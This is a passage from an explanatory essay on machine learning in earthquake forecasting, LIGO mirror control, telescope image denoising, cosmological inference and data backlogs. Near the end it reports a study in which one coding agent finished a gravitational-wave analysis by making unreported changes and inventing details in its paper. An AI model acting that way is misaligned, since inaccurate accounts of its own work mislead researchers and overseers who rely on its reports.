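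The neural models did worst after large earthquakes, probably because they ignored magnitude and so treated a magnitude 7 earthquake the same as a magnitude 3. Some also used only the last 20 earthquakes, while ETAS uses the whole history. These are faults in particular designs, so the result does not show that neural networks cannot forecast earthquakes. In quiet periods, the networks improved on ETAS's constant background rate, and their timing scores improved relative to ETAS's when the catalogue included smaller earthquakes. But no model, including ETAS, forecast the days with the most earthquakes well.

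Zhu's model, QuakeGen, divides the map into squares and forecasts how many earthquakes each square will have and how large the biggest will be. Its inputs are maps of recent earthquakes, including their magnitudes. Like the weather model GenCast, it can produce many possible futures from random noise.

QuakeGen matched ETAS on two regions from EarthquakeNPP, which earlier neural models had not managed. To do this, it combined a flexible model with the richer template-matching catalogue and a grid of squares 1.25 kilometres wide, finer than usual. For aftershocks worldwide, QuakeGen beat the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast, mainly by placing aftershocks along the fault instead of in a circle around the epicentre. The USGS forecast was easier to beat because it uses a simpler model than ETAS, with standard settings for each type of region.

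Small choices in a test can also change which model appears best. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that ETAS underestimated extreme counts by a factor of 8.3 with a magnitude threshold of 4.5, but by a factor of only 2.8 with a threshold of 3.0. A version of ETAS with one extra parameter that lets counts vary more widely passed the same test.

### One neuron

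An earlier dispute shows that a complicated model can easily get credit for a simple pattern. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would happen (*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, *Nature*, 2018). They used more than 131,000 mainshocks and aftershocks, according to Scientific American, and divided the area around each mainshock into cells 5 kilometres wide. The network estimated the probability of an aftershock in each cell from the calculated change in stress there. It did much better than the usual rule, which predicts aftershocks where the mainshock pushed other faults closer to slipping.

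The paper attracted worldwide attention and then criticism. In June 2019 the data scientist Rajiv Shah argued that its methods lacked basic precautions, and Synced (2019) reports that the researchers questioned his knowledge of earthquakes in their reply. In October *Nature* published *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019), which described a model that was just as accurate as the network but had two adjustable numbers instead of 13,451.

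The network had still found something useful, because it outperformed the usual rule. Its maps showed a raised risk within about 10 kilometres of the fault on all sides, which is close to a rule that aftershocks happen near the rupture. A model with two parameters can learn that rule, and the network's other 13,449 parameters added no measurable improvement, perhaps because the calculated stress changes contained little more usable information.

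### The last two hours

Forecasts based on past earthquakes can't warn of one that has no foreshocks. Seismologists have therefore looked for a *precursor*, a change that regularly comes before large earthquakes and not at other times. In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults may start to slip slowly about two hours before they break.

They used 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip where the earthquake later started. They then added up how well the real movements matched:

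S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²,

where u(t) is the movement recorded at time t, g the expected movement and σ the station's typical noise. Random movements should largely cancel, while real slip should add up. The sum rose in the last two hours. Only 0.03% of 100,000 sets of records from random times showed a similar rise.

The geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon reanalysed the data. GPS stations in the same region share some errors, for example from the atmosphere or uncertain satellite orbits, and these do not average out. When Bradley and Hubbard subtracted the movement common to the stations, the signal disappeared. They did not publish this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal, but *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) confirmed the result for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations.

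Bletery and Nocquet reply that the correction may also remove real slip. When they added an artificial precursor to real noise, the correction erased it, but with noise from other times, the correction usually made the artificial signal clearer. They also found that the observed signal was strongest when they assumed the true location of each earthquake, and that adding 19 more earthquakes strengthened it by their main measure.

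Their other tests were less favourable. When they randomly exchanged the expected movements among stations, 6.5% of the trials gave a signal at least as strong, far more than 0.03%. They accept that shared noise may explain a significant part of the rise. Three of the 90 earthquakes also supplied about 39% of the weight. By a standard formula, such uneven weights leave about as much independent evidence as a dozen equally weighted earthquakes.

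A later test suggests that joining daily records is another possible source of error. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 24 stations near the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. They found several hours of apparent slip when they joined records processed one day at a time, but not when they processed several days continuously. Although this is only one earthquake, on present evidence the precursor is more likely to be noise than slip.

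Even a real precursor might not allow useful warnings. Suppose a fault breaks once a century, and a detector checks it every two hours with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. Over the century's roughly 438,000 checks, the detector would give around 130 false alarms for each real earthquake. Bletery and Nocquet's signal barely shows in the combined data, so nobody could yet detect it before a single earthquake.

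### Earthquakes in the laboratory

Researchers have had more success with small faults in laboratories. In a typical experiment, a machine squeezes crushed rock between two blocks and slides them past each other at a steady speed. The rock repeatedly sticks and then slips. In 2017 researchers trained a program on the faint sounds from some of these cycles, and it could estimate the time left until the next slip from a short stretch of sound.

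The program could learn from dozens of complete cycles of the same fault, and the researchers knew the force on the blocks throughout. Laboratory faults also reliably start to slip slowly before they break, though Bletery and Nocquet note that this phase lasts only about a millionth of a second. It might last much longer on a natural fault, whose strength varies from place to place.

Zhu reports that similar methods now work on slow slip beneath the Pacific Northwest and on fault movement at Kīlauea, a volcano in Hawaii. Both places resemble the laboratory in that their movements repeat. The slow slip returns every year or so, and Kīlauea's crater floor dropped in dozens of similar steps in 2018. So far the methods estimate what the fault is doing now but do not predict its later movement.

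### Why progress has been slow

One explanation is that nobody measures the stress on faults at depth. Many large earthquakes start more than 10 kilometres down, and the deepest borehole reached about 12. Seismologists can estimate how much one earthquake changed the stress on nearby faults, but not how close those faults already were to breaking. Even that estimate depends on an uncertain model of the rupture. In tests on new earthquakes, forecasts based on stress have seldom beaten ETAS, according to Zhu.

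The short record is another obstacle. If a fault breaks every 150 years and has had instruments on it for 40, they have probably not recorded a large rupture. Researchers can't determine a fault's cycle from data covering only part of one, whatever analysis they use. They can combine records from many faults, but the faults differ, and so far this has produced the disputed GPS signal.

Parkfield, on California's San Andreas Fault, offered a rare chance to test both explanations. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there roughly every 22 years between 1857 and 1966, and the USGS expected another by 1993. Scientists surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, and there was no clear warning in the records. The pattern of past earthquakes and the nearby instruments were therefore not enough to forecast this one, although none of the instruments measured stress at the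 depth where it began.

The most pessimistic explanation is that a rupture's final size is not fixed when it starts. A large earthquake may begin exactly like a small one and keep growing because the next section of fault happens to be ready to slip. Owen reports that no known feature distinguishes foreshocks from ordinary earthquakes, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, no analysis of a rupture's first moments could reveal its final magnitude. Measurements of stress along the fault might still show how far a rupture could spread.

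These explanations could all be partly true. Much larger catalogues have improved forecasts only slightly, which suggests that most of the missing information is not in additional small earthquakes. But forecasters have only recently begun to use models that could exploit the extra data.

The most useful new data would be measurements of slow slip, taken close to faults before many earthquakes of different sizes. Paul Segall, a geophysicist at Stanford, told Owen that precursors will be hard or impossible to detect without very precise instruments near where the rupture starts. Borehole strainmeters, which detect tiny changes in the shape of the surrounding rock, are good candidates. Many large faults lie under the sea, so researchers would need instruments there too, possibly including fibre-optic cables.

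| What instruments near the fault record | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Slow slip before most earthquakes, and more of it before larger ones | Size is partly fixed early, and earlier instruments were too far away or too noisy |
| Similar slow slip before small and large earthquakes | A warning may be possible, but not of the final size |
| No slow slip, though the instruments could have detected it | Large earthquakes probably grow by chance from small beginnings |

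Laboratory experiments favour the first result, but Bletery and Nocquet say that existing data cannot show whether it holds for natural faults. To test the role of stress, researchers would also need to drill boreholes into the faults and see whether ruptures start or stop where the measured stress implies they should.

Cheap instruments would shorten the wait by letting researchers watch more faults at once. If they watched 100 faults that each break every 150 years, they would record a large earthquake about every 18 months, or 20 in 30 years. Some faults under the eastern Pacific produce a magnitude 6 earthquake every five or six years, so watching ten of them would capture 20 such earthquakes in about 11 years. But those faults would produce few earthquakes of magnitude 7 or 8, which researchers also need to learn whether large earthquakes start differently.

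## Machine learning that makes existing instruments more sensitive

Better analysis has helped earthquake forecasters only a little, perhaps because their instruments do not record what matters most. Astronomers often have an easier problem because the signal reaches the instrument, but noise hides it or standard methods miss it. Machine learning can help by controlling the instrument better during observation, removing noise from its output, or extracting more from data that are already fairly clean. Better control improves the data themselves. Denoising and extraction work on data already recorded, so by the data-processing inequality any extra information must come from elsewhere.

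### Steadier mirrors at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as merging black holes. It uses lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms with mirrors at their ends. Even the strongest waves have the same effect as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, while tides and ground vibrations cause disturbances about ten trillion times larger.

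Each mirror hangs from a series of pendulums, which suppress vibrations faster than about 10 hertz. A feedback controller counters slower ones by measuring the mirror's tilt and pushing it back. The controller must stay on because the powerful laser light in the arms also pushes on the mirrors and makes them unstable. But between 10 and 30 hertz, the tilt sensors record mostly their own noise, and the controller shakes the mirror by responding to it. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*, this control noise is the main limit on LIGO's sensitivity below 30 hertz. Reducing it would help astronomers find heavier black holes and could double the warning time before two neutron stars collide.

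*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) explains why the observatory's mirrors are hard to control. Stronger control holds them steadier against slow disturbances but adds more noise at the frequencies where astronomers look for gravitational waves. Weakening the control to reduce that noise may let the mirrors become unstable.

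Their method, Deep Loop Shaping, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. The team measured how LIGO's detector in Livingston, Louisiana, responds to control signals, built a simulation from the measurements and trained a neural network on it. Filters split the simulated signals into frequency bands, and each band receives a score between 0 and 1. The total is

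score = (steady alignment) × (little control noise at 8–30 hertz) × (no disturbance above 40 hertz).

Because the scores are multiplied, high scores can't make up for a low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is 0.08. The researchers also varied the ground vibrations and the instability of the mirrors during training, so that the network would not depend on one exact version of the detector. They fixed its weights before installing it.

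In 2024 they tested the network at Livingston on a single control loop, the hardest to stabilise, for well over an hour in total. It cut the loop's noise more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz, and up to 100-fold in parts of that range. Conventional controllers designed by computer optimisation had done about as well in simulation. But Buchli and colleagues judged them unfit for the real detector, partly because they were unstable, so part of the network's advantage was that engineers could safely install it.

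### From less noise to more detections

A loop that adds a hundredth of the noise does not make LIGO a hundred times more sensitive. Independent noises combine as

total noise = √(n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + …),

so if ten sources contribute equally, removing one lowers the total by only about 5%.

Lowering the total noise, however, greatly increases the number of detections. A gravitational-wave signal weakens in proportion to distance, so halving the noise at all relevant frequencies doubles the distance at which LIGO can detect an event. LIGO can then search eight times the volume and make roughly eight times as many detections. Even a 5% reduction in noise would yield about 17% more detections.

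Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) projects that extending the method to all of LIGO's mirror-control loops could add hundreds of detections a year. The Livingston test measured control noise, not detections, and LIGO describes the algorithm as "still a proof-of-concept". In their graph of the larger search volume, Buchli and colleagues assume that engineers have removed all technical noise, not just the noise from one loop.

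### Detectors designed by computer

Computers can also search for better detector designs. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, calculated that ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. To avoid testing them one by one, they simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable properties. Making a mirror perfectly transparent, for example, removes it from the design. A program could then move gradually from one layout to another, keeping changes that improved sensitivity and removing parts that made no difference. This method is numerical optimisation and does not require a trained network.

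After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the program found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. The researchers also optimised Voyager for each frequency range to make the comparison fair.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over original Voyager | Over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
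| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

The average gains are smaller than these maximums. For supernovae, the average gain is 1.6, which Krenn and colleagues estimate would raise the detection rate 3.8-fold. For the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, it is 4.1, which would raise the rate almost 69-fold, as the cube rule implies.

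These gains all come from simulations. The main comparison covers quantum and laser noise, and the researchers analysed thermal noise separately. They limited mirror weights, laser power and arm lengths to realistic values, and say that most of the designs would not need new kilometre-long vacuum tubes. Engineers would still have to build the detectors and keep their mirrors stable, so finding designs faster shortens only the first stage of getting a new detector running.

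### Removing noise from images

Astronomers usually reduce noise by averaging several exposures of the same patch of sky, which is called stacking. Stacking works best when the noise in each pixel is independent. But neighbouring pixels and successive exposures share some noise, and a program that learns the patterns in this shared noise can remove more of it than stacking does.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising*, trained a network called ASTERIS to do this for the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody has a noise-free picture of the sky to train on, so they took 16 exposures of each field, gave the network eight and trained it to match the other eight. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is s and the network's output is p. If the noise in the target exposures averages zero, the expected squared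 error is

(p − s)² + variance of the target's noise.

The network cannot predict the target's noise from the other exposures, so the second term stays the same. Training can reduce the error only by bringing p closer to s, even though nobody knows s.

Guo and colleagues added 50,000 artificial point sources to real images. When they required each method to find 90% of the sources, ASTERIS detected sources about one magnitude fainter than stacking did. A magnitude is a factor of 2.5 in brightness, so by the square-root rule, stacking would need about 6.3 times the exposure to detect sources that faint.

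They also checked the network against a deeper image of the real sky. Webb had photographed one field 168 times, and the full stack showed 168 sources in a crowded part of it (the matching numbers are a coincidence). From eight exposures, stacking recovered 50 of these sources and ASTERIS recovered 93. The eight exposures were apparently part of the full stack, but only 5% of it. ASTERIS still missed 75 sources, so denoising eight exposures did not match taking all 168.

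A denoiser can also invent structure. Where the exposures contain little information, it tends to output an average of the possibilities, as the weather networks trained on squared error do. Suppose 80% of faint smudges of a certain kind are galaxies and the rest are noise. The network will tend to draw each one as a galaxy at 80% of its usual brightness, on a smooth background. Software that looks for objects brighter than the surrounding noise may then count all of them as clear detections, although 20% are noise.

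The risk grows when new images differ from the training images. When Guo and colleagues applied the Webb network to images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, it produced some false sources, and they had to train another network. Duplicating exposures to reach the required eight also increased false detections, presumably because the copies contain the same noise, so it looks like a consistent signal.

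The faintest detections are the most valuable and the hardest to check. When applied to all 168 exposures, ASTERIS found 229 sources, 61 more than stacking did, but confirming the extra ones would take an even deeper image. In another field of the sky, it helped identify 162 candidates for very distant galaxies, about three times as many as earlier searches. Most of their distances are estimated from brightness in different filters, and astronomers need spectra to confirm them. Denoising can therefore save telescope time but also increase demand for it.

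### Simulation-based inference

Cosmologists' standard statistics don't capture all the information in their maps. The Dark Energy Survey (DES) measured the shapes of about 100 million galaxies in its first three years of data. Matter between these galaxies and the Earth bends their light and distorts their apparent shapes by around 1%, an effect called weak lensing. Cosmologists use the pattern of distortions to estimate the density of matter (Ωm), how clumpy it is (S₈), and a number, w, that describes dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion.

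The usual *two-point statistics* measure how similar the distortions are at pairs of points a given distance apart. These would capture all the information if matter were spread in a Gaussian field, a simple random pattern, but gravity has pulled it into clumps and filaments. To use richer statistics, cosmologists need the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the data for each possible set of parameters, but they usually have no formula for it.

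Simulation-based inference estimates the likelihood from simulated data. Jeffrey, Whiteway and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, applied it to the DES maps, and Williamson, Makinen and colleagues (2026) improved the method in a later paper with the same main title. The later version works as follows:

1. Researchers simulate 791 universes with different cosmological parameters.
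2. They cut each simulated sky into four areas shaped like the real survey, then add its gaps, noise and measurement errors. Repeating this with different noise gives 12,656 mock surveys.
3. Neural networks compress each survey, about ten million numbers, into seven numbers that preserve as much information about the parameters as possible.
4. Other networks learn the probability q of each compressed survey t, given its parameters θ, by minimising −Σ ln q(tᵢ | θᵢ). This sum is small when the networks give high probability to the results that the simulations produced.
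5. Researchers compress the real survey in the same way and apply Bayes' rule, so that the probability of θ is proportional to q(t | θ) × the prior probability of θ.

Poor compression makes the answer less precise but does not bias it, because the real and simulated surveys lose information in the same way.

In *SIMBIG*, Hahn, Lemos and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to the positions of about 110,000 galaxies. They trained on 20,000 mock catalogues and tried two richer statistics. One compares triangles of galaxies instead of pairs, and a neural network learned the other from the whole map. Using the better statistic for each parameter, they got errors 1.2 to 2.3 times smaller than in a standard analysis of roughly the same galaxies.

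### What the gains are worth in survey volume

Because error falls with the square root of survey volume, a method that makes an error k times smaller has the same effect as surveying k² times the volume, or four times the volume if it halves the error.

The DES papers also report a *figure of merit*, which grows as the joint range of plausible values for several parameters shrinks. A larger survey narrows the range for every parameter at once, so with n parameters the figure of merit grows as volume to the power n/2. Increasing it by a factor of F is therefore equivalent to surveying F^(2/n) times the volume. In the table, σ₈ measures clumpiness and is closely related to S₈.

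| Analysis | Parameters | Reported gain over standard statistics | Equivalent volume (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | σ₈ | Error 2.3 times smaller | 5.3 times |
| Hahn and colleagues | Ωm | Error 1.2 times smaller | 1.4 times |
| Jeffrey and colleagues | Ωm, S₈ | Figure of merit 2.1 times larger | 2.1 times |
| Jeffrey and colleagues | Ωm, S₈, w | 1.8 times larger | 1.5 times |
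| Williamson and colleagues | Ωm, S₈ | 2.9 times larger | 2.9 times |
| Williamson and colleagues | Ωm, S₈, w | 2.8 times larger | 2.0 times |

The nearly threefold gain that Williamson and colleagues report for all three parameters is thus equivalent to adding about one more survey of the same size. This conversion may overstate the gain. A companion paper on galaxy triangles, *SIMBIG* (2023), reports an error on σ₈ that is 2.4 times smaller and equates this with a galaxy sample about four times as large, whereas the square-root rule gives a sample 5.8 times as large.

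Williamson and colleagues also obtained smaller errors on Ωm and S₈ from three years of lensing data than a standard DES analysis did from six years of data on lensing and galaxy positions. The comparison is not exact, partly because they excluded values of w below −1 in advance.

### When the simulations are wrong

The main objection to simulation-based inference is that errors in the simulations carry over into the results. The DES simulations calculate gravity but leave out gas. In real galaxies, black holes and exploding stars push gas outwards, which makes matter less clumpy on small scales. A network trained on simulations without this effect could infer the wrong value of S₈ from real data.

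Williamson and colleagues left out the finest detail in the maps, where gas matters most. They then tested their method on 118 separate simulations, with and without an approximate correction for gas. The correction shifted the results by less than 0.3 of the typical error, which is within the survey's usual limit, but the correction is a model and could be wrong. Such biases matter more as precision improves. If a new method halves the random error but leaves the bias unchanged, a bias that was 0.3 of the typical error becomes 0.6 of it.

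Cosmologists also use *coverage tests*, which check whether a method's 68% ranges contain the true value in 68% of simulated cases. These tests can reveal overconfidence, but not an error that all the simulations share. Williamson and colleagues did not look at their cosmological results until they had finished testing. After they looked, they discovered that a software bug had concealed poor coverage. They changed the networks, and the results moved by less than 0.3 of the typical error.

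Simulations with the inferred parameters also reproduced the real survey's two-point statistics. This is reassuring about the overall model, but much of the new precision comes from information that two-point statistics do not contain.

Hahn and colleagues tested this more directly by applying their trained networks to 1,500 simulated catalogues made with different methods from the training set, including 1,000 from a different gravity simulation. They also limited the network that learned from the whole map so that it would not rely on details specific to one set of simulations. This limit is partly why its errors were slightly larger than those from galaxy triangles for most parameters. Protecting against simulation errors can therefore reduce the method's gain in precision.

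### Whether the gains repeat

The DES maps are a good test of repeated gains because researchers have analysed the same data several times. For all three parameters, the equivalent volume rose from 1 with standard statistics to 1.5 in 2024 and 2.0 in 2026. The 2026 analysis used the same simulations as the 2024 one and similar networks to compress the maps, so most of its improvement came from training the networks to add information that the two-point statistics lacked.

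The second gain was smaller than the first. The error on S₈ fell by about a fifth, but the error on Ωm hardly changed and the limit on w became slightly looser.

Nobody knows how much information remains in the maps. Williamson and colleagues cite a comparison in which their kind of compression recovered all the information in test maps, while the kind Jeffrey and colleagues used recovered 81%. If the same is true of the real maps, better compression alone would add little. Williamson and colleagues hope to gain more by combining additional statistics. The small-scale detail they left out might also help, but using it safely would require better models of gas.

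LIGO has a similar limit. Once a control loop adds less noise than quantum effects do, making the loop quieter brings almost no benefit. Engineers then have to work on another source of noise, and eventually they need better hardware.

A new method can still be useful for more than one instrument. Cosmologists plan to apply simulation-based inference to data from the Euclid space telescope and the Rubin Observatory. If the method improves DES results as much as doubling the survey volume would, it might do the same for these surveys. That would raise the output of each new survey by a constant factor, but it wouldn't make survey capacity grow faster. Williamson and colleagues expect the main difficulty will be making the simulations realistic enough, because random errors are smaller in larger surveys and so are less likely to hide a bias.

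## Where unread data, not instruments, hold discovery back

Cosmologists had analysed the DES maps several times by 2026, but other datasets contain records that nobody has examined. A faster analyst might find something new in those records without any new measurement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents, Language, Deep Learning and the Next Revolution in Science*, argue that many sciences are now in this position because instruments produce data faster than the available specialists can study it. They are physicists building an AI system to do this work, and they do not measure how much data remains unexamined.

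In 2023, 73 of the largest natural history museums reported holding about 1.1 billion objects, of which only about 16% had digital records that outside researchers could search. A specimen of an unknown species sits for about 21 years on average before someone publishes a description of the species. Software could speed up much of the work on this backlog, such as reading handwritten labels. But identifying a new species may also require DNA, and only about 0.2% of the museums' objects had genetic data online.

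Ecologists have shown that a backlog can shrink quickly. The Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania collected 3.2 million photographs from cameras triggered by passing animals, and volunteers labelled them by hand. In 2018 researchers reported that neural networks could label 99.3% of the images as accurately as the volunteers, which would save more than eight years of full-time work. Ecologists can use the resulting animal counts directly as measurements, but astronomers who work through a backlog often still have to check a list of objects with another telescope.

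### Seven million alerts a night

The Rubin Observatory's software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky from each new image and sends an alert for every spot that has changed. The public alert stream began on 24 February 2026 with about 800,000 alerts, and UW News reports that the observatory now produces as many as seven million a night. A person checking one alert per second around the clock would need 81 days to get through seven million.

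Automated systems called *alert brokers* sort the alerts. A broker first compares each alert's position with catalogues of known stars, galaxies and asteroids, which explains many of the changes. It then passes the object's brightness, colour and recent history to a trained classifier, which estimates the probability that the object is, say, a supernova or a variable star. Astronomers set filters, such as probable supernovae less than three days old in nearby galaxies, and receive a much shorter list of alerts.

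General-purpose language models can also classify alerts. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) found that the best ones can be more accurate than people but often fail to detect their own errors. None could reliably distinguish active galactic nuclei (bright regions around giant black holes) from variable stars. Wrong classifications that aren't flagged as uncertain can waste observing time on follow-up telescopes.

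Astronomers usually need that next telescope because brightness alone rarely shows what an object is. A spectrum, which spreads the light out by wavelength, can show which elements an explosion contains and how fast they are moving. Suppose one alert in 1,000 deserves a spectrum, or 7,000 a night, and each spectrum takes half an hour. One telescope can take 16 in an eight-hour night, so astronomers would need about 440 telescopes to keep up. Even before Rubin, they took spectra of only about a tenth of the short-lived events they reported.

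Radio telescopes have the same shortage. NRAO's *Rubin Observatory Alerts* explains how astronomers can ask the Very Large Array (VLA) in New Mexico to check an alert. Each check takes 12.5 minutes, including up to two minutes on the target. If the VLA did nothing else all day, it could check

24 × 60 / 12.5 ≈ 115 alerts,

or about one in 60,000. In practice the checks only fill gaps between other observations, and a request expires after 48 hours, so the VLA never observes some of the requests it has accepted.

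Better classification still helps because it makes each spectrum more likely to be of an interesting object. During Rubin's early months, astronomers discovered and followed up hundreds of short-lived events from its alerts. Making measurements with other instruments, rather than reading Rubin's data, now limits this work.

### Candidates and confirmed discoveries

Archive searches produce large numbers, but the numbers count different things.

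| Search | Data | Result | Confirmation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExoMiner | Candidates from the Kepler space telescope | 301 planets | Statistical |
| T16 | First year of data from TESS, a planet-hunting satellite | 10,091 new candidates | One planet |
| AnomalyMatch | 99.6 million small images from Hubble | About 1,400 odd objects, more than 800 of them new | Two researchers inspected the images |
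| NEOWISE search | A decade of infrared observations | About 1.5 million new candidate variable objects | Mostly classification by software |

Kepler and TESS record a star's brightness over time. A planet passing in front of the star causes a small dip at regular intervals, but a pair of stars eclipsing each other or a fault in the instrument can cause the same pattern. To *confirm* a planet, astronomers usually look for a second effect, such as the star moving slightly as the planet's gravity pulls on it. To *validate* one, they calculate that the other explanations are very unlikely. In 2021, NASA researchers validated 301 planets using ExoMiner, a neural network they had trained on signals already classified by experts. They required a probability of at least 99% that each signal was a planet, so a few of the 301 could still be mistakes.

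The T16 project has found far more planet candidates than it has confirmed. IFLScience's *10,091 new exoplanet candidates found in largest single discovery yet* reports 11,554 candidates, of which 1,052 were already known and 411 showed only one dip in their star's light. The team chose one new candidate to test, and Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates* reports that observations with a 6.5-metre Magellan telescope in Chile confirmed it as a hot planet about 3,950 light-years away. Eos' *Astronomers find 10,000 potential new exoplanets* says this planet is slightly larger than Jupiter, which makes it one of the easier kinds to confirm.

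One success in one attempt is little evidence of how many of the other 10,090 candidates are planets. The number of known planets rose from 6,000 in September 2025 to a little over 6,400 in November 2026, or about 340 a year. At that rate, confirming 10,090 more would take about 30 years. Some candidates will turn out false, but ruling them out also takes work.

The Hubble search needed less follow-up. Live Science's *Hundreds of new 'anomalies' in Hubble data defy explanation* reports that David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency trained AnomalyMatch to pick out unusual shapes. AnomalyMatch went through the archive in about two and a half days, while a person looking at one image a second for eight hours a day would need more than nine years. HotHardware's *NASA Says AI Found Hundreds Of Hidden Galaxies And Cosmic Oddities* reports that the two researchers then checked the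 highest-ranked images themselves.

An image is often enough to recognise two galaxies colliding. Images are less conclusive for a gravitational lens, in which one galaxy bends the light of another behind it, because astronomers usually need spectra to confirm that one is behind the other. Several dozen of the objects fitted no known class, and images alone may not explain them.

### How much research uses old data

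A large share of astronomy research already uses archives. Since the mid-2000s, astronomers have generally published more papers from Hubble's archive than from new Hubble observations. At the European Southern Observatory, roughly a third of papers use archival data. These figures don't measure how many discoveries came from old observations, and many papers combine old data with new.

Astronomers also struggle to keep up with one another's papers. Cantalloube and Noûs count 10,454 papers in the three main astronomy journals in 2025, about twice as many as in 2005. AI systems can help to search them. *AstroGenesis* (Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents for studying blazars, galaxies whose central black holes fire jets almost straight at the Earth. In tests, the system's search tool returned at least one relevant paper in its top five results for 77% to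 79% of questions. The researchers did not test in the same way whether the system's scientific conclusions were right.

### Data that nobody keeps

Some instruments produce more data than anyone can store. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and physicists keep only a few thousand of these events. The Square Kilometre Array's engineers expect its two telescopes to send roughly one terabyte a second to the processing centres and to add about 700 petabytes a year to the archive. If the telescopes observed all year, the stored share would be

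700 petabytes / (1 terabyte per second × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 2%.

Most of the reduction comes from combining raw signals into images, which preserves much of the useful information. But Cantalloube and Noûs expect the array will have to observe for less than 100% of the available time because it cannot save all its data. If so, computing and storage will limit how much the array can measure, and better compression would have the same effect as more telescope time.

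Throwing data away also rules out some later discoveries. In 2007 astronomers found the first *fast radio burst*, a brief and very powerful flash from far outside our galaxy, in data that the Parkes telescope had recorded in 2001. The flash lasted about five milliseconds. If the observatory had stored only one-second averages, the flash would have been 200 times fainter but the noise only about 14 times lower (the square root of 200), reducing the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 14. An AI system could search the full data before deletion, but it might miss kinds of signal it wasn't trained to notice.

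### Data that theory cannot explain

In other cases researchers have read the data but cannot interpret them. To find out what a planet's atmosphere contains, astronomers calculate how mixtures of gases would absorb starlight and look for the mixture that best fits the spectrum. This requires accurate data on how each gas absorbs light at the planet's temperature and pressure. Gaps in those data are one reason models fall short of the detail in JWST's spectra. Cantalloube and Noûs say solar astronomers have similar difficulty interpreting small features that appear in sharper images of the Sun.

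The planet K2-18 b shows how much a result can depend on the model used to fit the data. In April 2025 a team led from the University of Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from living things. Other astronomers fitted the same JWST data with different gases, or with no clear sign of any gas, and found no strong evidence for dimethyl sulphide. Faster analysis lets researchers try many more mixtures, but if several fit equally well, they need better molecular data or more observations to choose between them. AI could speed up the computer calculations that provide some of the molecular data, but other molecular data require laboratory experiments.

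### AI agents that run whole analyses

If there are too few analysts, AI agents that can carry out a complete analysis should help most. Agents did badly in early tests. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers in 111 tasks. The best model averaged 22%.

*Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agents measurements of how stars move and asked them to work out the orbits of any planets. To pass, an agent had to fit the data closely, beat a model with no planets, find the right number of planets and come close to their true orbits. No agent passed on any of the 20 sets of real data, all of which astronomers had already solved. Every submitted answer beat the model with no planets, and 40% fitted the data closely, but only 27% had the right number of planets and none had sufficiently accurate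 orbits. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer. The agents had at most 25 minutes per task, and companies have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Agents can also finish an analysis by departing from their instructions. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compared two coding agents on simulated data for the Einstein Telescope, a planned European detector. Claude Code finished in about 3.5 minutes, but made unreported changes and invented details in its paper. Codex took about 16 minutes, stopped to diagnose problems, and wrote a shorter, more accurate account.

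Some failures come from the papers that agents try to reproduce. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, found that 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* left out or left unclear at least one choice needed to reach the published number. They studied another paper in detail, on old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Three ways of choosing the stars, two ways of treating the crowded part of the sky and two ways of correcting distances gave

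3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses.

The agents ran all 12 and got values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs for how far the stars spread out. Only one matched the published value of about 2.7. The paper mentioned the distance correction that mattered, but the agents did not connect it with this calculation until they had seen its effect. The preprint, still a draft, does not name the models, so it is hard to tell whether current models have this weakness.

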